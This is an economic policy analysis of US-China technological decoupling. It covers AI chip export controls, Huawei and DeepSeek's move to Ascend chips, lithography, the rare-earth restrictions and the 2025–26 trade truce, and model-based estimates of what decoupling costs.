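Chinese buyers of American chips have no comparable protection. Washington loosened its H200 rules and tightened others within a year. Because a new rule can cancel a licence, Beijing has little reason to let Huawei's customers return to Nvidia.

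### How much a small alternative is worth

The damage a supplier can do by withdrawing rises steeply as it nears complete control of an input. Economists often describe demand with a constant elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's version with another's. If a supplier with a share s of the spending on an input withdraws, the effective cost of that input rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)).

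With ε at 3, losing a supplier that has 95% of the market multiplies the cost by about 4.5, while losing one with 85% multiplies it by 2.6. A ten-point drop in market share matters much less when the supplier's share is smaller, since going from 50% to 40% only reduces the multiple from 1.4 to 1.3.

Clayton and colleagues use the same expression for the cost of a basket of imports. Their full measure of power is the share of profit that buyers in the target country would lose, which also depends on how much those buyers spend on the input and how much of it is already made at home. The table applies their formula to an input that takes 10% of buyers' spending and is half home-made, with ε set to 3 for imports. Like the paper, it assumes that home-made and imported versions are half as easy to substitute for each other as imports from different countries.

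| Hegemon's share of imports | Cost of imports multiplied by | Buyers' loss of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 6% |
| 85% | 2.6 | 15% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 10 | 28% |
| 100% | no imports left | 43% |

Home production limits these buyers' loss to less than half of their profit, even in a complete cut-off. But the loss still rises steeply as the hegemon's share of imports nears 100%, growing more between 95% and 100% than between 50% and 95%.

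A country can become much more secure by moving a small part of its spending to a new supplier, while keeping most of its existing trade. The new supplier doesn't gain the power that the old one loses. If China provided 10% of the world's financial services, for example, many medium-sized countries could resist American pressure without becoming vulnerable to Chinese pressure.

### From banks to chips

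The paper focuses on finance and bases its estimates on 2019 data. The United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import, and these are hard to replace. Clayton and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 1.78 for finance and 6 for everything else. At those values, a fall in the hegemon's share from 90% to 80% cuts the cost multiple from 19 to 8 in finance, but only from 1.6 to 1.4 in other goods and services. The main estimates put everything outside finance into one group, so they don't show how much power a country gains from controlling the supply of chips.

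The mechanism applies quite well to AI chips, though. Nvidia's CUDA platform becomes more useful as more people write software for it, just as a payment system becomes more useful as more banks join. Epoch AI describes a similar feedback loop in engineering. AI companies push Nvidia's hardware to its limits and expose its faults, and Nvidia then fixes the software and improves the next chip. Chinese labs could help Huawei in the same way, but only if they use its chips.

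Other parts of the model fit chips badly. A bank that loses access to payments is in trouble the same day, but a data centre cut off from new chips keeps running on the ones it has. Buyers can also stockpile chips and parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024 took effect.

The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at their old prices. Banks might do this more easily than chip factories, which need years to add capacity. In 2026, Huawei could not meet demand even within China. Until it can grow, a Chinese supplier with 5% of a market may therefore provide much less protection than the formula implies.

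The estimates assume a small economy, which China isn't, and the model has only one hegemon, so nobody in it can retaliate as China can with rare earths. The biggest difference, however, is that the model describes a threat rather than a ban. Its hegemon gains because the targets give in and keep buying. Washington has offered China no terms for Nvidia's best chips since 2022, so Chinese buyers had nothing to lose by investing in substitutes. The H200 policy, with its 25% charge on revenue, looks more like the bargain in the model.

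*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same three economists, examines whether a hegemon should press foreign companies or their governments. To stop sales of lithography machines to China, for example, Washington could press either ASML or the Dutch government. Pressing companies works especially well when the aim is to keep a country from adopting a rival technology with strong economies of scale, such as Huawei's equipment. Each company that drops the technology makes it less attractive to the others, but none of them takes this effect into account. A government would, but it can also compel companies that the hegemon cannot reach directly. The model assumes that governments are passive when the hegemon presses their companies, but Beijing is not passive.

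### Huawei makes more chips, but not better ones in every respect

Huawei's output has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip, has about half the computing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Across all models, the 1.5 million chips have the combined computing performance of about 880,000 H100s.

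Much of this production isn't a real substitute for imports, because it contains foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, hardly more than in 2026.

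Doing without foreign suppliers has forced Huawei to compromise on its new chips. It shrank the Ascend 950's two main dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, produces too many defects on large ones. Half of the 2026 output is a version with cheaper memory, which moves data at half the speed of the memory in the previous year's chip. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three at TSMC for similar chips.

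Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its largest system planned for 2026 joins 8,192 of them, while a standard Nvidia rack joins 72. The figures aren't directly comparable, because any chip in Nvidia's rack can reach any other at full speed, but the chips in Huawei's system cannot. Huawei's system suits work that programmers can divide so that most communication stays between neighbouring chips.

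The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips also depends on the task. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips are about equal in how fast they move data to and from memory per dollar. The speed of moving data often limits how fast a model writes its answers. Huawei's chips are therefore a better substitute for answering users than for training new models.

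### DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience follows this pattern. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. On December 1, 2026, however, it published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek itself used this code in production.

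*DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures for DeepSeek's live service on Huawei's chips. With an average input of about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user. That would be fast for almost any chip, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97% of the input from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. The figures show that Huawei's chips can support a large commercial service, but that their performance depends heavily on DeepSeek's software.

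*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship between the two companies as an exchange. DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove what its chips can do. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

The same engineering loop once helped Nvidia. The investor Kai-Fu Lee recalled on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited DeepSeek to consult its young engineers, who suggested changes to the design of Nvidia's chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) dates the visit to around 2024 and quotes a person close to DeepSeek who called work with Chinese chipmakers one of its priorities for 2026. In the model's terms, the controls pushed one of Nvidia's most useful customers into improving the home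 version. By publishing the code, DeepSeek also made it easier for other companies to switch, which raises ε for all of them.

But the theory also implies that the United States keeps most of its leverage in AI training. Until a Chinese lab trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, those chips meet only part of what labs need.

### Lithography, the slowest substitute

Chinese factories depend on immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the most advanced lithography tools they can legally buy. These are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet machines. They print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure, and manufacturers can reach 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer repeatedly. ASML has 98.7% of the market, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

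In July 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which chip factories were testing. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day on news of the programme. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not produce such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

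The news doesn't yet refute that forecast. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment". *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts planned Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China's prototype extreme ultraviolet machine has not made any chips. Outside lithography, Chinese toolmakers have moved quickly, and they sell far more equipment for etching circuits and depositing materials.

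The formula shows why investors might care about five machines. If the new machines were as good as ASML's and cost the same, ASML's share would fall from 98.7% to about 95%. With ε at 3, the cost multiple from losing ASML would fall from 8.8 to 4.5. But the new machines are unproven, and their maker could not quickly build another hundred if ASML stopped selling. How well they protect against a cutoff will depend more on how fast production grows than on the first deliveries.

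### Needing fewer chips

A country can also protect itself by using less of the input. If buyers in the table spent 5% of their budget on it instead of 10%, their losses would fall by about half. Chinese AI developers have moved in this direction. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, adapting them with fewer resources and running them on small devices.

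Researchers counted how often developers copied the code of language-model projects on GitHub, a software-sharing site, to build on it. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted access to advanced chips.

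Open models also help, because no foreign supplier can withdraw a model that a Chinese company has already downloaded. Huawei took this route earlier with phones, developing the open operating system OpenHarmony after it lost access to parts of Google's Android.

The timing suggests that the controls encouraged this shift, but Jin and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. Developers everywhere had reasons to economise, and the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Beijing and Washington were also both promoting open-source software before the controls. The larger Chinese response around export-control events is harder to explain this way, though the release of a popular model at about the same time could produce a similar jump.

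### More patents, less profit

The theory treats substitution as costly, and patents offer a way to check this. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) summarises a study that measures decoupling by patent citations. The study compares how often each country's patents cite the other's with how often they cite their own. The two countries are fully decoupled if neither's patents cite the other's, and fully integrated if each country's patents cite the other's as often as their own. If Chinese patents cite American ones more than American patents cite Chinese ones, China depends on American technology, and vice versa.

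Han and colleagues then matched the patents with the accounts of listed companies. In more decoupled sectors, Chinese companies produced more patents, but their profits, productivity and market value fell, a pattern the researchers call "reinventing the wheel". American companies showed little effect. The Chinese results agree with the model, in which the domestic version is worse than the import it replaces. They also mean that a rising count of Chinese patents is weak evidence that substitution is going well.

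When the United States put Chinese companies on the Entity List, those companies and the firms downstream of them made less profit and innovated less. But firms upstream became more productive, and their research became more original. "Upstream" refers to the flow of ideas between patents, so these firms aren't necessarily suppliers. Still, the result suggests that pressure on one group of companies can strengthen the technology that group builds on.

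The data cover 2000 to 2021, before the broad chip controls. They also measure what companies earn. The losses show that self-reliance was expensive, but Beijing could still accept lower profits in return for security.

### Would China have done this anyway?

One objection is that China wanted technological independence long before the American export controls of October 2022. Its 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, and the 14th, which began in 2021, both made self-reliance in technology a national priority. Han and colleagues found that China's dependence on American technology peaked in about 2009, a decade before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. If the controls only gave Beijing another reason to do what it already planned, lifting them would not bring Chinese buyers back.

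However, the Chinese state's ambition for independence did not by itself produce decoupling. By the same patent measure, the two countries' technology became steadily more integrated from 2000 to 2021, even as China grew less dependent. Beijing's programme for "strategic emerging industries", which Washington saw as a bid for self-sufficiency, was associated with more integration in the sectors it supported. Companies in those sectors had better cash flow, but their innovations did not measurably improve.

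American pressure seems to have changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the aims of the Chinese government. 凤凰网 describes the US blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019 as the moment when many Chinese technology companies first understood, in concrete terms, that they could suddenly lose access to a chip or an operating system. They still bought Nvidia's chips whenever they could. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, and turned seriously to Huawei only as Nvidia supplies became less certain.

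Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that governments will prepare before anyone threatens them, so it can't settle whether early Chinese plans for self-reliance were a defence against expected pressure or reflected a wish for industrial growth and prestige that had little to do with the United States. Most of the evidence that the controls had an effect comes from changes, around the time of particular American decisions, in how developers used code and how companies innovated. It suggests that the controls sped up and redirected an effort that was already under way.

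The H200 offer of 2026 tested whether relaxing export controls would slow China's effort to build substitutes. Beijing blocked most of the chips, which it might have done either because it wanted independence for its own sake or because it expected Washington to reverse its policy again. As long as American policy is easy to reverse, the motive makes little difference to how long the separation lasts. It would matter if Washington found a way to make a lasting promise, because a government that was only protecting itself could then more safely buy from abroad.

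## Chips against rare earths: mutual leverage and short truces

China showed that it could hurt American factories by withholding rare earths, so since 2025 Washington has made several short-term promises about chips, though no lasting one.

### How each side learned what the other could do

In April 2025 President Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20% he had added since taking office. On April 4 China matched the 34% tariff and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. One of the seven, dysprosium, protects the electric motors in F-35 fighter jets from heat, as Chatham House's *China’s rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington’s military primacy* (2025) explained. Another, yttrium, goes into coatings that keep jet engines from melting.

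The licences hurt manufacturers within weeks. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were 73% lower than a year earlier (S&P Global, 2026). *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) reports that some manufacturers had only about a week's stock of magnets and that Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan.

China could do this cheaply. It earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024 (Fishman 2026, *How to Fight an Economic War*). Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. Companies can soften such a loss by rationing and drawing on stocks, but even a tenth of that damage would be over 17 times what China earned from the exports.

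Washington made concessions over the summer. It eased restrictions on chip-design software and approved sales of some Nvidia and AMD chips in return for a share of the revenue, according to *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026). China kept its licensing system.

A second round began on September 29, when BIS published the Affiliates Rule. It extended American export restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a company already on the blacklist. Huawei and others had been getting American technology through subsidiaries that were not on the list. The rule would have brought thousands more Chinese firms under the restrictions.

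Ten days later China announced controls modelled on America's foreign direct product rule. From December 1, a company anywhere in the world would need Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or if the maker had used Chinese refining or magnet technology. China would refuse most licences for military users and review semiconductor applications case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

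On October 30 Trump and Xi met near Busan and suspended both sets of rules for a year. China suspended only its October rules. Its April 2025 licensing system stayed in force, so Beijing could still decide the quantity of rare earths each country received. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) nevertheless described the general licences China had promised for American buyers as "the de facto removal" of every mineral control since 2023.

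### A year of short deliveries

China used that discretion unevenly. Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. China exported about a quarter more magnets than average worldwide, but 9% fewer than average to the United States. Of the six destinations he studied, only the United States received below-average amounts of every rare earth metal.

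The American shortfall varies by product. The table combines Evenett's figures with those from Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) and CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*.

| Chinese shipments to the United States | Compared with | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets, November 2025 to April 2026 | Same months, previous four years | −9% | Evenett |
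| Magnets, 2026 up to July | 2022–2024 average | −20% | Semafor |
| Mixed and alloyed metals, November 2025 to April 2026 | Same months, previous four years | −60% | Evenett |
| Yttrium, April to December 2025 | Eight months before the controls | −95% | CSIS |

A later CSIS analysis found that American rare earth imports were nearly 75% below their pre-restriction level a year after Busan, according to Newsroom America's *U.S. Rare Earth Imports Still Nearly 75% Below Pre-Restriction Levels* (2026). Some of the gaps matter little, because the United States makes few magnets and so had seldom bought neodymium or dysprosium metal from China. But yttrium shortages made some aerospace suppliers temporarily stop production, according to a Reuters report cited by Silverado (2026). Gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, is also scarce. Its price outside China reached a record $1,850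 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*.

American officials complained all year about the supply of rare earths from China. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House announced that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium and neodymium, but China's own summary did not mention rare earths, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). Washington also stopped saying that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls, which Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) took as a sign that the United States had accepted the licensing system. In July the US Trade Representative,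 Jamieson Greer, told the Senate that supplies were still too low, according to Seth's *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (2026). Magnet shipments to the United States fell by a fifth between July and August, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

Greer said the two governments had earlier agreed to extend the truce by six months at a time, but in September they settled for two months, to January 10, 2027, because of concerns about compliance. China put its part of the extension into effect on November 9, the day before the truce would have lapsed. Ten days later, Washington's licensing rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect, the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders were still warm in public and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026),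 in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Greer said any further extension would depend heavily on whether China delivered rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". He also said the chip rule only closed loopholes, so Chinese retaliation would be disproportionate, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). So both governments accept the truce but disagree about what it forbids.

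### The argument from deterrence

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had reason to attack first. Strategists called this mutually assured destruction. Natalucci and Rebucci argue that an economic version now restrains the United States and China. The two sides don't need equal strength, as long as the weaker one can do more harm than the stronger one is willing to accept. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the danger "mutually assured disruption".

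Washington and Beijing both escalated in 2025, then both stood down while keeping their rules ready for use. Natalucci and Rebucci contrast this with what they would expect if only America had leverage, which is that Washington would escalate and Beijing would make concessions. On calls with investors in late 2024, company executives talked far more about American technology restrictions than about Chinese mineral restrictions, but by the end of 2025 the gap had nearly closed.

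The theory came after the events of 2025, so those events can't test it very well. The following year is a fairer test, with mixed results. Neither government has brought back the rules it suspended at Busan, though each has accused the other of bad faith. But Natalucci and Rebucci wrote in August 2026 that mutual vulnerability "prevents further decoupling", and the new chip rule followed three months later. They could reply that they also expected low-level competition to continue. If so, deterrence may explain why the two countries have avoided a complete break, but it doesn't stop them from separating gradually.

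The leaders' personal interests could also explain some of the restraint. Trump wants China to buy more from American farmers, and in Shenzhen he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If the restraint depends more on the two men than on their countries' leverage over chips and rare earths, it could end when either leaves office.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

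A government can deter its rival only with harm that it hasn't yet inflicted. Fishman explains that this creates a conflict between two American goals. To deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, Washington should let China become dependent on American technology and threaten to cut it off, but to weaken China before any attack, it should cut China off now. Since 2022, Washington has mostly cut China off from the best AI chips, so it can't deter Beijing by threatening to withhold them. It can still threaten to withhold what China is able to get, such as chip-design software, older chips and whatever Huawei's unlisted subsidiaries buy.

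Economic leverage also weakens as the target finds other suppliers, which can give its holder a reason to use it early. Suppose Washington would gain 30 by enforcing its harshest controls but lose 100 if China cut off rare earths in response. Washington therefore holds back. If new refineries halve that loss every two years, it falls below 30 after about three and a half years. The threat then no longer deters Washington, although a cutoff would still hurt. Beijing can foresee this, so if it wants a large concession, it should demand one well before then. Washington faces the same problem as Chinese chips improve.

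Using leverage early, however, speeds up the search for substitutes. Within a year of China's first controls, the US government had committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earth mines, refineries and magnet factories, by CSIS's count. A supplier that wants to keep its leverage may therefore do best to restrict sales to its target only mildly, and to sell plenty to everyone else so that they have less reason to pay for new mines. The pattern Evenett found fits this strategy. He suspects a policy of "divide and rule", but warns that export figures reflect demand as well as what Beijing allows.

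Nuclear deterrence works partly because nobody can mistake or disown a large nuclear attack. A late export licence is much more ambiguous. Smith (2026) reported in *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* that in September 2026 some Chinese suppliers were turning down American orders for fear of repercussions from Beijing. If officials never issued an order, Washington has no clear violation to punish. Beijing also took open steps that fell short of breaking the truce. Seth (2026) reported in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* that in June it added ten American companies to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement. Washington responded to the short deliveries mainly by extending the truce by two months instead of six. The United States can take small steps too, and by Greer's description the chip rule is one, because it closes a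 loophole. Neither side wants to give up the whole truce over one such step, so the steps accumulate.

A president also can't fully bind the rest of the US government. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS had been preparing for some time, set off the crisis of October 2025 while the two governments were still observing an earlier tariff truce. Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit* reports that the Supreme Court then struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs. The administration plans to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act instead, and expects to publish a review before the end of 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China, when it extended the truce, warned that it would adjust its own tariffs in response to US actions. Congress could also upset the bargain, for instance if the Senate passes the House bill on renting computing power to Chinese companies.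 Greer said that the Treasury, the Commerce Department and his own office now agreed on the new chip rule, but that their disagreements had gone through a process that can reach the president.

### Who can replace the other's input first

American mines are further along than American refineries and magnet factories. Mountain Pass in California produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, about a third of what the country used. But China accounts for 90% of the world's refining and 93% of its magnet manufacturing, according to Evenett. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium are the hardest to replace. No company outside China produced dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities until May 2025, when the Australian firm Lynas did so at a plant in Malaysia.

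Estimates of how long the United States needs to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths differ because they measure different things. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the country can break China's leverage in two years. Natalucci and Rebucci put meaningful independence in refining at least five years away, and Fishman notes that a typical rare earth mine takes nine years to start producing. CSIS expects the projects with government purchasing agreements to meet a considerable part of military demand by about 2030, but doubts whether they can supply commercial industry as well. Starting January 1, 2027, the Pentagon bars its suppliers from using Chinese rare earths and magnets, a deadline that CSIS thought might not be feasible.

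The military estimate probably matters most for deterrence, because a shortage that stops weapons production would worry Washington more than one that delays car production. The formula for a lost supplier implies that the first alternative suppliers reduce the damage from a cutoff more than later ones do. China's leverage could therefore weaken considerably while it still refines most of the world's rare earths.

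But the truce can slow this work, because investors have less reason to finance mines elsewhere when Chinese material is cheap and available. The Pentagon tried to solve this problem in July 2025 by guaranteeing MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 per kilogram for its main product for ten years. The October 2025 rules would have created another obstacle by restricting the transfer of Chinese refining and magnet-making technology, and China could bring them back when the truce lapses.

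China seems to need longer. Natalucci and Rebucci report estimates of 5 to 10 years before it can make its own leading chip-design software or extreme ultraviolet machines. An analysis in War on the Rocks therefore concludes that America's leverage from semiconductors will outlast China's leverage from rare earths, which it calls a "single-use weapon". The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, argues that China's leverage has peaked and is declining.

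America's leverage from chips will probably last longer than China's from rare earths, but "single-use" is too strong a description of China's. China restricted rare earths in April 2025, threatened much wider restrictions that October and kept deliveries to the United States short through 2026, and Washington still needs the supplies. China's restrictions also do damage faster, because a carmaker without magnets stops production within weeks, while a data centre without new chips keeps running. Beijing may therefore have the advantage in a confrontation lasting a few months, but Washington probably has it in one lasting a decade.

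For the next few years, both governments have good reason to renew the truce each time it runs out, because a break would hurt either of them more than another few months of complaints. Each also uses those months to reduce its dependence on the other, so a later break would hurt it less. A long run of renewals would therefore be poor evidence that the truce was becoming more secure. Neither side can easily tell when the truce will stop being worth renewing, because stockpiles are often secret and new refineries often open late. Washington might think it is ready for a cutoff when it isn't, or Beijing might think its leverage is about to run out and use it while it still works.

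## What decoupling costs and who pays

Each truce gives Washington and Beijing time to become less dependent on each other, but that independence costs money. A country has to build refineries it could otherwise have done without, and its companies lose customers abroad. Economists have measured some of the damage that export controls have already done to American companies, and have used models to estimate the cost of a wider split. Those estimates range from a fraction of 1% of output to more than 10%, largely because economists have modeled splits of very different sizes.

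### The IMF's model of a technological split

Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, modeled what would happen if rival countries almost stopped trading high-tech goods with each other. Later work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) builds on the approach they developed. They defined high-tech goods as electronics, machinery and transport equipment, which include phones and cars as well as AI chips, so the split they modeled is much wider than the one American chip controls have produced.

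In the model, countries lose output through three channels. The first is lost trade. If the United States blocks Chinese electronics, Chinese exporters earn less, so they invest less and hire fewer people. American buyers turn to other suppliers and usually pay more, so they can afford less.

The second channel is misallocation. A country that can no longer import certain goods has to make more of them itself, even if it is bad at making them. Workers and capital then leave the industries where they produce the most.

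The third is slower spread of knowledge. Cerdeiro and colleagues used patents and research spending to estimate how much countries learn from each other. Between 2000 and 2013, foreign research added roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading technological countries. They assumed that no knowledge would pass between the separated countries for eight years, and that productivity growth would then return to normal over three years without making up the lost growth. A country that lost 0.1 points of growth a year would end up almost 1% less productive permanently.

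China's official research spending implied implausibly large benefits for other countries, so the researchers scaled the spending down to match China's output of international patents. Even then, China contributed more to the other leaders' productivity than any European country did. China's research has grown greatly since 2013, so the United States would probably lose more through this channel today.

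The six scenarios divide the world in three ways: China against the United States, China against the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and a three-way split between China, the United States and Germany. Each division has two versions, one in which other countries can keep trading with everyone and one in which each must join the bloc of its largest trading partner. The table shows the long-term change in output from misallocation alone, in percent.

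| Split | Others must align? | China | US | Japan | Korea | Malaysia | Germany | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–US | No | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| China–US | Yes | −1.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| China–OECD | No | −2.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.9 | +4.4 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| China–OECD | Yes | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
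| China–US–Germany | No | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| China–US–Germany | Yes | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −2.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |

If China and the United States alone stop trading high-tech goods, they bear nearly all of the cost, and it is small. If every other country has to align with one side, Korea and Germany lose more than either rival because they are open economies that trade heavily with both. Mexico gains because most of its trade is with the United States, where it no longer has to compete with Chinese goods.

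Malaysia shows how much it matters whether a country can trade with both sides. It gains 4.4% when China and the OECD stop trading directly, presumably because it can sell to each what they used to buy from the other, but it loses 0.5% if it has to choose a bloc. China does worst in that second scenario because only four small countries trade more with it than with the OECD as a whole, which leaves it with almost no trading partners.

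Adding lost trade and slower learning raises the losses to about 5% of output for many economies in the harsher scenarios. China usually loses the most. But when only the two rivals separate, slower learning hurts the United States almost as much as it hurts China. If other countries have to align with one side, slower learning becomes the largest of the three American losses. The model implies that the United States has been learning a good deal from China, although American debate about decoupling tends to focus on what China could learn from the United States.

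### What the model leaves out

The model omits cuts in foreign investment and in services that companies sell through local branches, both of which would add to the cost. It also omits industrial policy and incompatible technical standards. A government that subsidises a replacement for lost technology might recover some of the output, as Beijing hopes to do with Huawei's chips, but it would have to pay for the subsidies. Incompatible standards could make the losses hard to reverse even if relations improved.

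The model also assumes that households and companies know exactly what is coming, so it leaves out the kind of panic and sudden shortages that China's magnet licences caused in 2025. It is therefore better at estimating the cost of a split after ten years than in the first ten weeks.

It offers little evidence about AI in particular, because its trade data come from 2015 and it treats a lost shipment of AI processors much like any other lost shipment of electronics. If AI raises productivity across the economy, as a general-purpose technology should, then a country cut off from the best chips or models could lose far more than its imports of them were worth. The loss could be smaller if the country can still get open-weight models from abroad.

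### Why later estimates can't be compared

*The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer version of the IMF's model to estimate what would happen if China and the OECD countries undid the integration of the previous two decades. It covers both reshoring, in which countries buy more from their own producers, and friend-shoring, in which they import as much as before but buy less of it from rivals.

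Reshoring reduces world output by 4.5% in the long run. This loss is surprisingly large, since the share of goods that countries buy at home rises by only three percentage points for parts and investment goods, and by one for consumer goods. It is large because many parts cross several borders before they reach a finished product, so a barrier raises costs again at each stage. China loses 6.9%, and the OECD regions lose between 3.8% and 10.2%, with the more open economies generally losing more.

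The cost of friend-shoring depends on how governments do it. If they impose regulatory barriers, which raise costs without bringing in revenue, world output falls by 1.8%. China then loses 6.8%, Korea nearly 4% and the United States about 1%. If they tax each other's exports instead and use the money to subsidise friendly suppliers, the world loses 0.4% and the United States gains 0.1%. Cerdeiro and colleagues consider the first method more realistic.

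They also estimated how much the average quality of each side's supplies would fall if all trade in a single industry stopped. For chips, China would lose about 5% and the OECD nothing. For environmental goods, a group that includes pollution-control equipment, China would lose 11% and the OECD 5%. Across all goods, each side would lose about 8%. Chips are thus an unusually good choice for a government that wants to hurt China without hurting itself.

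The 5% figure probably understates what China loses under the actual controls. The exercise lets each side replace the lost goods with good substitutes from the rest of the world. Taiwan isn't in the OECD, so in the exercise China could apparently keep buying Taiwanese chips. Washington's foreign direct product rule is meant to prevent this for the most advanced chips. The data also end in 2018, before AI processors became so important.

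The largest headline figure comes from the consultancy EY. Its *Mind the (supply) gap* (2026) estimates that the United States, the eurozone and Britain would have to invest $23.6 trillion by 2050 to duplicate the supply chains that now run through China. The American share is $13.7 trillion. EY started with the value that China adds to the goods these economies buy and export, then calculated how much more they would have to produce at home to replace it and how much capital their industries have historically needed to produce that much.

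Spending would start at $126 billion a year in the United States and rise steeply, reaching $1.8 trillion a year across all three economies by 2050. The average is about $940 billion a year, more than the $800 billion that EY cites for investment in the American AI build-out in 2026. If governments borrowed the money, their deficits would grow by nearly 1% of GDP. If companies paid, those in the most exposed industries might have to double their investment.

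However, this money would build factories that produce goods. The economic loss comes from spending it on duplicating existing factories instead of on something more useful, and from higher running costs afterwards. EY estimates that Western factory prices for selected components are typically 20% to 100% above Chinese ones. EY advises companies on where to locate production, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it expects decoupling to be only partial and uneven. *Trump has tried to decouple from China* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Mats Persson, an EY strategist, on the sums required: "We're not going to achieve these levels of investments."

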